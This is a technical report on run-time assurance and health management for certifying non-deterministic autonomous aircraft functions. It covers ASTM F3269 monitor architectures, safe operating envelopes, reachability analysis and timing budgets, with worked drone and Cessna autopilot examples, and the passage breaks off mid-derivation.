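# Run-time monitoring and health management as a route to certifying non-deterministic autonomous systems

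## Why autonomous functions are hard to certify, and what a monitor is meant to change

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a method of keeping a vehicle safe while an unproven function controls it. A safety monitor, which is simpler than that function and backed by full evidence of its correctness, tracks the vehicle in operation. If the vehicle nears the edge of its safe operating envelope, the set of states and conditions in which operation counts as safe, the monitor passes control to an equally well-assured recovery function. Engineers propose RTA mainly for autonomous functions, such as a neural network that steers an aircraft or finds a runway in a camera image. Aviation authorities normally require design-time assurance, which is evidence from before use that a component meets its requirements. For autonomous functions, that evidence is hard to produce and sometimes impossible. The proposal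 also includes health management, which means detecting, diagnosing and predicting faults and deciding how to respond, because an envelope that suits a sound aircraft is wrong for one with a failing actuator.

### What certification asks for

The rules for large airliners show this demand most clearly. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one accepted way of complying with them. The applicant lists the failure conditions that the aircraft's systems could cause, ranks them by severity, and shows that the severe ones are correspondingly rare.

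| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
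| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They then assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions on an aircraft and divided this allowance equally among them, giving each 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure was not derived from measurements of software. The FAA does not treat it as sufficient either. As a rule, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and a calculated 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

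The scheme fits unmanned aircraft less well. In *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) expected the same principles to apply, but noted that the rule exists to keep passengers in the air or land them safely, whereas a designer might reasonably design an aircraft with nobody aboard to crash in a safe place.

An engineer can estimate the failure probability of a pump or a relay from records of how often the part breaks. A programming mistake, by contrast, is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever a triggering input arrives. Exhaustive tests and direct inspection can find such mistakes in simple systems. In complex or tightly integrated systems, testers cannot list all the states or cannot run all the tests, so the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and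 implementation. The rigour of this process depends on the severity of a possible failure and is recorded in the last column of the table.

The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must trace the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by test that it meets each one. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* adds that the code must implement exactly what the specification contains. These rules assume that somebody can write down in advance what the software should do. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) identifies the same assumption behind civil certification, which relies on complete specification and verification of correct behaviour before operation.

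### What "non-deterministic" can mean

Discussions of autonomy often attribute the difficulty of certification to non-determinism, a word that covers several properties, some of them fairly harmless. For example, a route planner that samples candidate paths at random may return different paths for the same situation, but it repeats itself exactly if the designer fixes the seed of the random-number generator. If the randomness has to stay, the designer can still write a requirement that every path must meet and check each path against it.

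Timing can vary too. The same code may take longer on one run than on the next, and a late control command can be as dangerous as a wrong one. Some processors permit no guaranteed upper limit on execution time, as Kästner (2015) conceded in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a system safety mailing list. His remedy was to choose a predictable processor and prove the limit rather than rely on statistics. A mailing-list post is a weak source, but a project can plan and pay for this remedy.

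Learning in service is an obstacle to certification. An adaptive flight controller adjusts its own parameters in flight, for example to cope with a damaged wing, so the aircraft may later behave differently from how it did when the applicant tested it. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* traces the problem to DO-178C and its predecessor DO-178B, whose requirements-based tests assume software that does not adapt. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reviewed five decades of research and found no truly adaptive, learning flight controller in commercial use.

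A neural network whose weights stay frozen after training always gives the same output for the same input on suitable hardware, so The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, says in a glossary that this kind of model may be deterministic. The first certification efforts in aviation concentrate on such models.

A frozen network's behaviour is repeatable but not necessarily predictable. Training sets the weights from examples, so engineers have no hand-written rules to trace back to requirements, and good results on test images do not establish what the network will do with an image unlike them. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, a paper on self-driving cars, trace the difficulty to the lack of a specification. Engineers use machine learning for perception because they cannot state concisely which inputs should produce which outputs, and without that statement a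 verifier has nothing to check the network against. Certification also requires a failure rate, which is no easier to establish. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, knew of no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components and no agreed way of demonstrating their assurance. They mention one group that claimed to have a method for an aviation application but kept its substance from public scrutiny.

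So learning in service and the opacity of learned functions obstruct certification, while randomness and timing mostly make it more expensive. Some functions fail certification because the developer wants to use an off-the-shelf autopilot or automotive computer whose maker will not supply the source code or development records. *ASTM F3269*, an account of the industry standard on run-time assurance by Nagarajan, Kannan and others who worked on its revision, includes such components among the candidates for the method, although their behaviour may be deterministic.

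### Why testing cannot fill the gap

If nobody can verify the function from its design, an applicant might hope to operate it until the record is convincing. At the rates in the table the arithmetic rules this out. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 99% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, the tester needs a T so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would come through without a failure only one time in a hundred:

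e^(−λT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100)/λ ≈ 4.6/10⁻⁹ = 4.6 billion hours.

That is about 525,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 525 years for a fleet of a thousand. A single failure during that time raises the total to about 6.6 billion hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reached the same conclusion by a slightly different calculation. It considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and still 114 years with ten thousand.

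Most of Butler and Finelli's paper deals with possible ways round the problem. One is to find bugs, fix them, and extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted this kind of growth model to published data on six programs and calculated that finding the last bug before the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Another is to test faster than real time, which helps with slow systems. For a system that handles one input a day, they estimated that the necessary test would take about 16 months. Faster testing helps much less with a digital flight control system, which takes ten inputs a second or more.

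The remaining option is redundancy, and their argument about it also applies to monitors. Suppose three separately written versions of a program vote on each output, and each version fails once in a million executions. At one execution per second, the voted system has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ over an hour if the versions fail independently. If they do not, the probability could be as high as 10⁻². In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million input cases, coincident errors were far more frequent than independence would predict. A monitor is also a second piece of software backing up a first, so an applicant who multiplies their failure rates must give the assessor a reason to believe that the two fail independently.

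Road vehicles have a less demanding target. Jackson and colleagues cite 275 million miles as the distance needed for 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. A large fleet can cover that distance, but Jackson and colleagues object that the statistical evidence no longer holds once the code changes, and this objection also applies to aircraft.

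Testing still finds errors and can support claims of moderate reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". That may be enough where a failure would matter little. Fenn and colleagues say that a learned function with no monitor or backup might present an acceptable risk if its safety requirements are minimal, but they think this is unlikely if the requirements are more demanding.

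### Bounding the vehicle instead of proving the function

Run-time assurance changes what the applicant has to show. Under design-time assurance, the applicant must show that the function meets its requirements, with the rigour that its worst failure calls for. Under run-time assurance, the applicant must show that the vehicle stays inside the safe operating envelope whatever the untrusted function commands, as long as it operates in conditions that the monitor and the recovery function can handle. The untrusted function itself remains uncertified. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that readers easily mistake the method for a way of certifying complex flight controllers. In their account, it keeps the operation safe by putting a certified system around the uncertified function.

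The argument depends mostly on the phrase "whatever the untrusted function commands". Let E be the envelope and R the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the recovery function can still keep the vehicle inside E. The argument then needs two results.

1. The monitor always transfers control before the vehicle leaves R, allowing for delays in sensing and switching.
2. From any state in R, the recovery function keeps the vehicle inside E.

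If both hold and the vehicle starts in R, it never leaves E. Neither result depends on how the untrusted function works, so the applicant needs neither a failure rate nor a specification for the neural network. The 10⁻⁹ requirement now applies to the monitor, the recovery function and the switch between them, which need the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. The method helps only if those parts are simple enough to meet DO-178C in the ordinary way.

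The claim also covers only safety. A monitor that never lets the vehicle move would satisfy it, as Jackson and colleagues observe of cars, and so would one that cut short every flight. The envelope protects only against hazards that the monitor can detect. Detection is manageable for an aircraft's speed or altitude, but much harder when the hazard is an obstacle that only a neural network can recognise.

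### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Aircraft designers used monitors like these well before the current interest in machine learning. Fenn and colleagues report that the 1996 edition of ARP 4754, an industry guide to aircraft development, describes the arrangement under the name active-monitor parallel design. Typically, designers assign level A to the simple monitor and only level C to the complex channel. In a related case, Jackson and colleagues report that the Boeing 777 runs a highly optimised controller together with a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747 and holds the aircraft within that design's envelope.

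Seto and colleagues named the general form the Simplex architecture in 1998. Their immediate aim was to upgrade a control system safely while it was running. Sha took the idea into aerospace in 2001, describing it as using simplicity to control complexity. Two controllers run in parallel, one built for performance and the other built from conservative technology for assurance. The designer defines a safe region of states and, inside it, a smaller region from which the conservative controller can always recover. The conservative controller takes over when the system reaches the boundary of this smaller region, which is R in the argument above.

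Nagarajan and colleagues trace the later steps. In 2013 Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term "run time assurance" to the framework. They provided mathematics for computing the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and considered which computations to do before the flight and which during it. In 2015 Schierman and colleagues described monitors at several levels of control, from stabilising one aircraft to planning for a fleet, and outlined the safety argument that an applicant might present. In 2016 Hook and colleagues considered autopilots for small piloted aeroplanes. They pointed out that the untrusted function need not be a complete black box, so an applicant can claim partial credit for any assurance work its developers have already done.

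ASTM International, a standards organisation, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017, for unmanned aircraft, and a revised edition in 2021. F3269 has a wider purpose than Simplex, which protected a plant or a vehicle during upgrades. The standard offers an alternative to design-time assurance for meeting a function's safety requirements. It still supports upgrades, and one of the revision's stated goals is to let developers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with as little change to the certification as possible. If authorities accept this, it answers the objection about changing code, because the safety argument does not depend on the untrusted function's record.

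### Health management

Health management began with maintenance and fault response. Operators want to replace parts before they fail, and a crew or onboard computer has to select a response when something does fail. Detection shows that something is wrong, diagnosis identifies the faulty part, and prognosis estimates how the fault will develop and how long the part will stay usable. The response may be a repair order, a switch to a backup or an early landing.

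Certification already relies on some of this work. The FAA accepts periodic checks for latent failures, which go unnoticed when they occur, and for approaching wear-out as part of the case that a severe failure condition is rare enough. If an applicant cannot eliminate a latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, one accepted practice is to keep the product of its failure rate and the time it can go unnoticed at or below 1/1000. A part that fails unnoticed once in 100,000 hours would then need a check at least every 100 hours. The FAA prefers automatic checks to maintenance tasks at long intervals.

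Health management affects safety more directly when it is combined with a safety monitor. If an actuator weakens, the recovery function can no longer turn or climb as sharply, so the recoverable set shrinks. The monitor may then intervene too late if its trigger threshold, the limit at which it intervenes, stays the same. Health management would have to adjust that threshold in flight, whereas before its output might only have been used to schedule a repair. An optimistic estimate of the actuator's condition therefore becomes a hazard, because it could delay recovery until it is too late.

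In this report, the inner loop stabilises the aircraft, and the outer loop guides it along its path. Flight-control engineers use the terms this way, as do Schierman and colleagues. To avoid confusion, this report does not apply them to the fast cycle of monitoring and the slower cycle of health assessment, and refers instead to the monitor and health management.

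## Dividing the system into trusted and untrusted parts

An applicant using run-time assurance must first decide which parts of the system the safety argument will rely on. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes a general layout in which four assured components surround one untrusted function. A component or an item of data counts as assured if the applicant has enough evidence that it meets an acceptable level of rigour. The layout is functional, so a designer may put several components on one computer or spread one component over several computers.

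### From the sensors to the controls

| Component | What it may receive | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Any outside data, assured or not, plus the untrusted function's output if the monitor is to examine it | Checked data, with figures for accuracy, precision, update rate and delay |
| Untrusted function | Anything, since ASTM sets no requirement on its inputs | Its output, to the switch and, where the monitor examines it, to the input manager |
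| Safety monitor | Data from the input manager, and notice that a recovery function is unavailable | One choice of source, to the switch |
| Switch | The monitor's choice, and the outputs of both functions | The chosen output, to the vehicle |
| Recovery function | Assured data from the input manager only | Its output, to the switch |

The checks come first because the evidence for the monitor holds only if its inputs are valid. A monitor that correctly intervenes at 500 feet gives no protection if the altitude it receives is wrong. The input manager conditions all unassured data by dropping or marking values that cannot be right. For example, a compass heading sent as a 32-bit number could arrive as 70,000 degrees. The input manager also checks all data, including assured data, for dynamic consistency. It compares independent measurements using a known model of how they should relate. A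 change in altitude, for instance, should match the measured rate of climb. Conditioning does not catch a wrong but plausible value, and two sensors with a common fault may agree with each other.

When Nagarajan and colleagues wrote their account of the revision, the working group had not decided whether the untrusted function's output should also pass through the input manager. In the published edition, the output passes through the input manager on its way to the monitor but goes directly to the switch. The designer therefore has to make sure that a malformed command cannot disable the switch.

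F3269 does not cover the integration of hardware and software. If the untrusted function shares a processor with the monitor, the applicant must show by other means that the function cannot overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time. ASTM recommends partitioning but does not require it.

### Monitoring the outputs or the vehicle

ASTM lets the monitor examine what the untrusted function commands, what the vehicle does, or both. Suppose a neural-network autopilot commands a steep dive. A monitor that reads commands can block this one before the nose drops, but it needs a rule that separates acceptable commands from dangerous ones. The same command may be harmless at 5,000 feet and fatal at 200. A monitor that tracks altitude and descent rate needs no rule about commands, and it also detects descents with other causes, such as a strong downdraught. However, it reacts only after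 the descent has begun, so it must intervene at a higher altitude.

Whether to monitor a function's output or the vehicle's behaviour depends mainly on what the applicant can specify. If the applicant can define a valid output, monitoring the output gives an earlier warning. It may be the only practical choice for a function such as sensor fusion, whose errors may not affect the flight path immediately. For a learned function without a specification, monitoring the vehicle's behaviour is usually better, because engineers can set limits on altitude, speed and position without knowing anything about the function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that takes this approach. Its monitor checks the drone's position and terminates the flight if the drone leaves a permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated area.

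### Assigning assurance levels

The trusted components take on the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise need. The applicant determines that level by assessing how a failure of the function could affect the aircraft. If it is level A, the applicant must develop the input manager, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to level A, instead of just the original function.

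This exchange probably saves effort for the cargo drone, since comparing a position with a boundary takes little code. The saving is less certain when the monitor has to judge a learned function's output. Fenn and colleagues warn that simple range checks may not show whether such an output is safe in its context, and that adding more checks makes the monitor harder to verify.

The recovery function can take as much work to assure as the monitor. A drone that loses its route planner can land, and a landing routine is fairly easy to assure. But if an unstable aircraft depends solely on the untrusted function to stay in the air, the recovery function must also stabilise it, so the applicant still has to certify a flight controller, though perhaps a simpler one.

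ASTM also tells designers not to use the method as a substitute for designing the untrusted function well. Repeated recoveries in one mission may mean that the function is performing improperly, according to the 2017 text in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions.

### Coverage, worked through for an autopilot

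ASTM defines coverage, the conditions in which the trusted parts work, as

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

Each R is the set of operating points where the applicant has shown, before use, that a particular recovery function can keep the vehicle safe. Each M is the set of operating points where a particular monitor can detect misbehaviour. If the intended operation extends beyond D, the applicant must add a monitor or a recovery function, or forbid operation outside D. If D consists of separate regions, the untrusted function may not control the vehicle while it crosses from one to another.

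A study for the FAA by Skoog and Hook (2019), *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft*, contains figures that show how a gap arises. It proposes these speed limits, in knots, for an autopilot in a Cessna R182, a light single-engine aeroplane:

| Flap setting | Lowest speed | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 80 | 160 (135 with landing gear down) |
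| 10° | 80 | 135 |
| 20° | 65 | 90 |
| 40° | 60 | 90 |

Suppose the applicant wants the autopilot to fly everything from the climb to the final approach, at 60 to 160 knots, and that the pilot, who is the recovery function, can recover the aircraft from any point within the limits. The monitor receives the airspeed, but light aircraft generally have no flap-position signal, so it cannot determine which row applies. A lower limit of 60 knots would let the aircraft slow to about its stalling speed with the flaps up, while a lower limit of 80 would make the monitor disconnect the autopilot during a normal approach at 75 knots with 20° of flap. Only speeds between 80 and 90 knots are acceptable in every row, so coverage shrinks to that band.

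The applicant could close the gap with a flap sensor, which the aircraft's owner, Adaptive Aerospace Group, was developing. It could also forbid use of the autopilot with flaps or landing gear down. This restriction restores coverage from 80 to 160 knots, but the pilot must fly the approach. ASTM makes the designer responsible for keeping the system within its coverage, so an assessor should ask what enforces the restriction.

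ASTM's formula is too generous because it counts a point as covered if any monitor and any recovery function work there, even if the monitor detects only excessive bank and the recovery function corrects only low speed. Nagarajan and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable recovery function. An applicant can meet it by calculating coverage separately for each hazard.

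### The FAA study of light-aircraft autopilots

Skoog and Hook wanted a cheaper way to put autopilots into light aircraft. Loss of control causes more than 40% of fatal accidents in US general aviation, which is mostly private flying. An FAA steering committee estimated that autopilots would halve the loss-of-control accidents that happen at night or in poor visibility. But a simple autopilot cost $20,000 to $25,000 installed in a Cessna 182, partly because of certification, and some aircraft were worth less than that.

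With the proposed outer loop integrity verifier, a cheap autopilot stays uncertified, while a certified monitor tracks the data entering it and the commands leaving it. If the aircraft is heading for a state from which the pilot could not recover, the monitor disconnects the autopilot and the pilot takes over.

In a first trial, the researchers fed deliberately unreliable position data to the autopilot of a small drone. The monitor compared successive positions and handed control to a human pilot when the change exceeded a preset limit. The handover worked, but it happened several times in each flight, and it was sometimes unclear who was flying. Pilots testing an automatic ground-avoidance system on the F-16 similarly thought they had flown a recovery that the system had started slightly before them. After experimenting with a delayed alert, the drone team concluded that the alert must be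 prompt and forceful.

The University of Tulsa then calculated how much the pilot's reaction time matters, using a simplified aircraft that can only roll. A bank angle beyond 90° counts as unsafe. The controls can produce a roll acceleration of up to 90 degrees per second squared, and damping slows the roll by 2 degrees per second squared for each degree per second of roll rate. Suppose the monitor disconnects the autopilot while the aircraft is rolling towards the limit at p degrees per second. The controls stay neutral for t seconds until the pilot reacts with full opposite control. The bank angle then grows by a further

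p/2 − 22.5 ln(1 + p·e^(−2t)/45) degrees.

At a roll rate of 40° per second, a pilot who reacts instantly stops the roll within about 6°, so the monitor can wait until the bank reaches 84°. If the pilot takes half a second to react, the roll continues for about 14°, and the monitor must act by 76°. If the pilot does nothing, damping alone stops the roll after 20°, so the monitor must act by 70°. The half-second is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes a perfect pilot response. Skoog and Hook do not expect a formula like this for a real aircraft, whose roll affects its other motions, and they call for a full model of pilot reaction.

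A second case study planned a flight version for the Cessna. The aircraft already had a certified autopilot, but it does not account for airspeed and can stall the aircraft if engine power is too low for the climb it is holding. The team had no access to its inner workings, so they proposed adding an uncertified autopilot whose maker could program it to misbehave on purpose. The monitor would disconnect this autopilot by closing the same circuit as the disconnect button on the pilot's control yoke. This exposed a flaw in the division between trusted and untrusted parts, because nobody had shown that an uncertified autopilot would respond to the disconnect signal. Cutting the autopilot's power avoids this dependence, but the autopilot then takes longer to re-engage. Skoog and Hook report no flights of the Cessna system and say that several of its limits need more thought.

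The weakest part of the proposal is its choice of the pilot as the recovery function. The outline safety case relies on the pilot's training and licence, and on the pilot having time to respond. But autopilots are fitted largely because pilots become disoriented at night or in cloud, and an autopilot that disconnects at that moment returns the aircraft to a disoriented pilot. In ASTM's own example of ground-collision avoidance, by contrast, the pilot is the unassured function, because a licensed pilot may occasionally be disoriented or incapacitated. Skoog and Hook recognise the difficulty and mention a parachute as an alternative. A parachute or an assured wing-leveller would be easier to defend when the pilot may be unable to fly.

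### Safety nets for neural networks

A different division is possible if the correct answer is known for every input. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) combine a neural network with a table of its own mistakes. They run the trained network on every point of a grid of inputs, compare each answer with a reference table, and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system checks the table of mistakes first and uses the network only if the input is not there. The system needs no recovery function because the table corrects individual answers without taking control away from the network.

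Christensen and colleagues tested the idea on simplified versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to turn, climb or descend. The networks gave the right advice at 99.65% of grid points for horizontal manoeuvres and 97.77% for vertical ones, and the stored corrections supplied the rest. The complete horizontal system took up 4.76 MiB of memory and the vertical one 222.83 MiB. They compare this with at least 4 GiB for a table-based ACAS X, but their simplified versions have far fewer states. A plain array with one byte of advice per grid point would need only about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one. They estimate that better encoding would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB. These results don't show that the method saves memory at full scale, where they expect one horizontal subsystem to have about 1.2 billion states instead of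 53,792.

The guarantee of correctness applies only at the grid points. Between them the system rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate. The method therefore suits functions with a few bounded inputs that can sensibly be divided into a grid, and with a trusted reference answer for each grid point. A collision-avoidance table meets these conditions, but a network that finds runways in camera images doesn't, because nobody can list all the images or write down the right answer for each. Christensen and colleagues argue that safety nets satisfy several objectives in guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), but this is their own reading, not a decision by the agency.

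### Upgrading the untrusted function

The 2021 edition of the ASTM standard added the goal of making upgrades easier after certification, but it does not guarantee that upgrades will need no renewed approval. The requirements also do not list which changes qualify.

The argument still holds after a change if it never depended on what changed. For example, a developer might retrain a route-planning network on more data but keep the same outputs, computer and operating conditions. The new weights do not affect the argument if the monitor checks only the drone's position and speed, and the monitor's limits allow for the worst command the planner could send.

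Other upgrades affect the monitor indirectly. In the Tulsa model, an autopilot that uses at most half of the available roll control can roll the aircraft at up to 22.5° per second, while one that uses all of it can reach 45° per second. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to detect a fault and disconnect the autopilot, the aircraft can roll up to 9° in that time instead of 4.5°. A monitor with a trigger threshold based on the gentler autopilot would then act too late. A new version that can fly in conditions that were off limits to the old one needs a fresh coverage analysis, and one that takes more processor time needs new evidence that the monitor still runs on schedule. If the monitor judges the function's outputs, its rules may also be wrong for the new version, causing missed faults or nuisance interventions.

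Evidence about the old version of the untrusted function may not apply to the new one. An applicant who claimed partial credit for testing the old version has to repeat the tests or give up the credit. A safety net depends even more closely on one version, because its table lists the mistakes of a particular trained network. Any retraining requires a new run through the whole grid and a new table.

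An upgrade can also change how often the trusted parts have to act. Suppose the recovery function fails once in 10,000 interventions. If the old version needs an intervention every 1,000 hours, the combination fails about once in ten million hours. If the new version needs one every ten hours, the combination fails about once in 100,000 hours, even though the monitor and the recovery function are unchanged. An approval that permits upgrades therefore needs to limit the intervention rate, and the operator needs to record that rate in service.

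## Setting the safe operating envelope and the trigger threshold

The monitor's trigger threshold has to leave enough time for recovery without causing needless interventions. To justify a threshold, the applicant uses three sets of states, each inside the one before.

### Three nested sets

Suppose a small drone is flying towards a boundary that it must not cross, such as the edge of the area where it may fly. Its state consists of its distance d from the boundary and its speed v towards it. The recovery function brakes the drone, and the applicant can guarantee a deceleration b of 4 m/s².

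The largest set is the envelope E, which here contains every state with d ≥ 0. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls it the constraint set and warns that a violation may already be unavoidable from a state inside it. Suppose the drone is 20 m from the boundary and flying toward it at 20 m/s. It is still inside E, but it needs v²/2b = 50 m to stop, so even if it brakes at once, it will cross the boundary at more than 15 m/s.

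The recoverable set R excludes such states. For the drone, R contains the states with d ≥ v²/2b, so at 20 m/s the drone must be at least 50 m from the boundary to be in R.

The smallest set, P, contains the states in which the untrusted function may keep control. A measured state belongs to P if the vehicle is certain to stay in R until the recovery function takes effect, for any commands the untrusted function gives in the meantime and any measurement error within the stated bound. The edge of P is the trigger threshold, which must lie inside R because every monitor has some measurement error and delay.

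### Forward invariance and control invariance

Control theorists use invariance to prove that recovery works from every state in R. A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if no trajectory that starts in the set ever leaves it. A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, some sequence of commands within the vehicle's physical limits would keep the vehicle in the set.

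A set is control invariant if some controller could keep the system inside it, and forward invariant if the installed controller does so. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest control-invariant subset of E the viability kernel. R is never larger than this kernel and is often smaller. If the drone could brake at 8 m/s² but its recovery function uses only 4 m/s², the kernel at 20 m/s extends to 25 m from the boundary, while R still ends at 50 m. An assessor should therefore ask which controller the applicant assumed when calculating the set.

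Proving invariance directly from the definition would mean examining every possible trajectory. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a theorem by Nagumo reduces this to a check at the boundary. The set is described by a smooth function h that is positive inside, zero on the boundary and negative outside, with a gradient that does not vanish on the boundary. The set is forward invariant under a controller if and only if h is not decreasing at any point where h = 0.

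For the drone moving towards the boundary, h = 2bd − v². The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so

dh/dt = −2bv − 2vu = −2v(b + u).

With full braking, u = −b and the rate is zero, so the drone follows the edge of R and comes to rest exactly at the boundary. With any weaker braking the rate is negative, and the drone leaves R. At the edge of R, then, only one command is safe, and nobody can count on an unproven function to choose it. (Barrier-function filters apply a related condition throughout the set and correct commands gradually.)

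### How to obtain the sets, and what each method costs

The drone's safe envelope is easy to calculate because it has only two variables and its braking is constant. A rigid aircraft needs twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, and more for its engines and actuators.

The easiest limits to obtain are those that test pilots have already established, such as the speed ranges that Skoog and Hook proposed for the Cessna. Each extra variable adds only one more range. But separate ranges describe E, not R. A distance of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s may each be acceptable on their own but unrecoverable together. Test pilots can explore only a limited number of combinations, and the most informative ones are dangerous to fly.

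A Lyapunov function accounts for combinations of state variables, such as position and velocity. Its value, which often resembles energy, never increases under the controller. A system that starts where the function is below a given value therefore stays there, which makes that region forward invariant. Hobbs and colleagues work through a damped mass on a spring whose position x and velocity v must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v², and the states where it is at most 1 form an ellipse inside the permitted square. The ellipse covers about 69% of the square, but solving the equations of motion directly shows that the controller keeps the mass safe from about 94% of the states in the square. A monitor that relied on the ellipse would therefore intervene needlessly in about a quarter of those safe states.

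The method usually involves that loss. For systems with polynomial equations, a computer can search for a suitable function with moderate to high computational effort. Hobbs and colleagues caution that for complex systems with many variables, the resulting set may be far smaller than the largest safe set.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis aims at the largest set itself. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the edge of E, counted as negative outside. The method computes

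V(x) = the maximum, over all permissible command sequences, of the minimum of l along the resulting trajectory.

V(x) is thus the smallest margin the vehicle will have if it responds optimally. A safe response exists wherever V(x) ≥ 0, so these states form the viability kernel. An applicant who uses this set as R must either install the optimal response or repeat the calculation for the recovery function actually installed.

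Standard solvers store V on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a four-variable problem with 31 points per variable, or about 920,000 cells. At that resolution each added variable multiplies the number of cells by 31, so six variables need 890 million cells and twelve need about 8 × 10¹⁷, which would fill three million terabytes at four bytes per cell. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables and gives computing times of seconds to minutes even for small problems. Weekly and Bayen's solver is faster, taking 9 milliseconds for three variables and 16 for four on a workstation graphics processor, but the limit on variables is harder to raise because the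 grid still grows exponentially.

Wang and colleagues note that engineers can split a large problem into smaller ones or use a simplified model, though both require more design work. The drone example uses a simplified model that leaves out the drone's attitude and instead allows for a delay before full braking.

Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables, as well as a test of the learned filter on a radio-controlled car. But *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that sets learned this way are approximate and carry no formal guarantee. An applicant who took the threshold from such a network would be putting an unproven function inside the monitor. The network could still supply a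 candidate set for another method to verify, though with many variables the verification may be as hard as the original problem.

Simulation can test a state without a description of R. The onboard computer predicts what would happen if recovery began from the current state. The state passes if the predicted path stays inside E for a fixed time and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill or a circular holding pattern. For example, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path of a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up and compares that path with a terrain map.

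Running one simulation remains computationally practical with many variables, so this method is the natural choice for aircraft. However, its predictions become less accurate further ahead. The computer also checks only separate points along the path. At 20 m/s and ten points per second, the points are 2 m apart, so the check could miss a thin mast between them.

Mapping the set before the flight by running many simulations brings back the problem of dimension. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) finds that the number of samples needed depends intrinsically on the number of variables, the time horizon and the accuracy wanted. In the paper's experiments, choosing difficult samples reduced the number needed but did not change how fast that number grew.

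### The timing budget

ASTM's 2017 edition, whose text appears in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, divides the time between a measurement and a completed recovery into four parts:

- Input delay, while sensors take measurements and the input manager checks them.
- Decision delay, while the monitor reaches its verdict and the switch changes the source of commands.
- Recovery-function delay, until the recovery function begins to manoeuvre the vehicle.
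- Response delay, from that moment until the recovery has made certain that the vehicle will not cross its limits.

The threshold has to allow for all four delays. Suppose the drone takes 0.2 s to measure and check its position, 0.1 s to decide, 0.05 s to switch and 0.15 s to tilt into full braking. It then takes 0.5 s in total before the drone slows at the guaranteed 4 m/s². Its measured position may also be wrong by 5 m.

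If the drone holds 20 m/s during the delay, it travels 10 m and then needs another 50 m to stop. Adding the 5 m position error gives a threshold of 65 m.

This calculation contains an assumption that the safety argument does not permit. It takes for granted that the untrusted function holds its speed, although the monitor may be acting precisely because the function has gone wrong. Suppose the drone can accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s². With position error ε and delay τ, the threshold becomes

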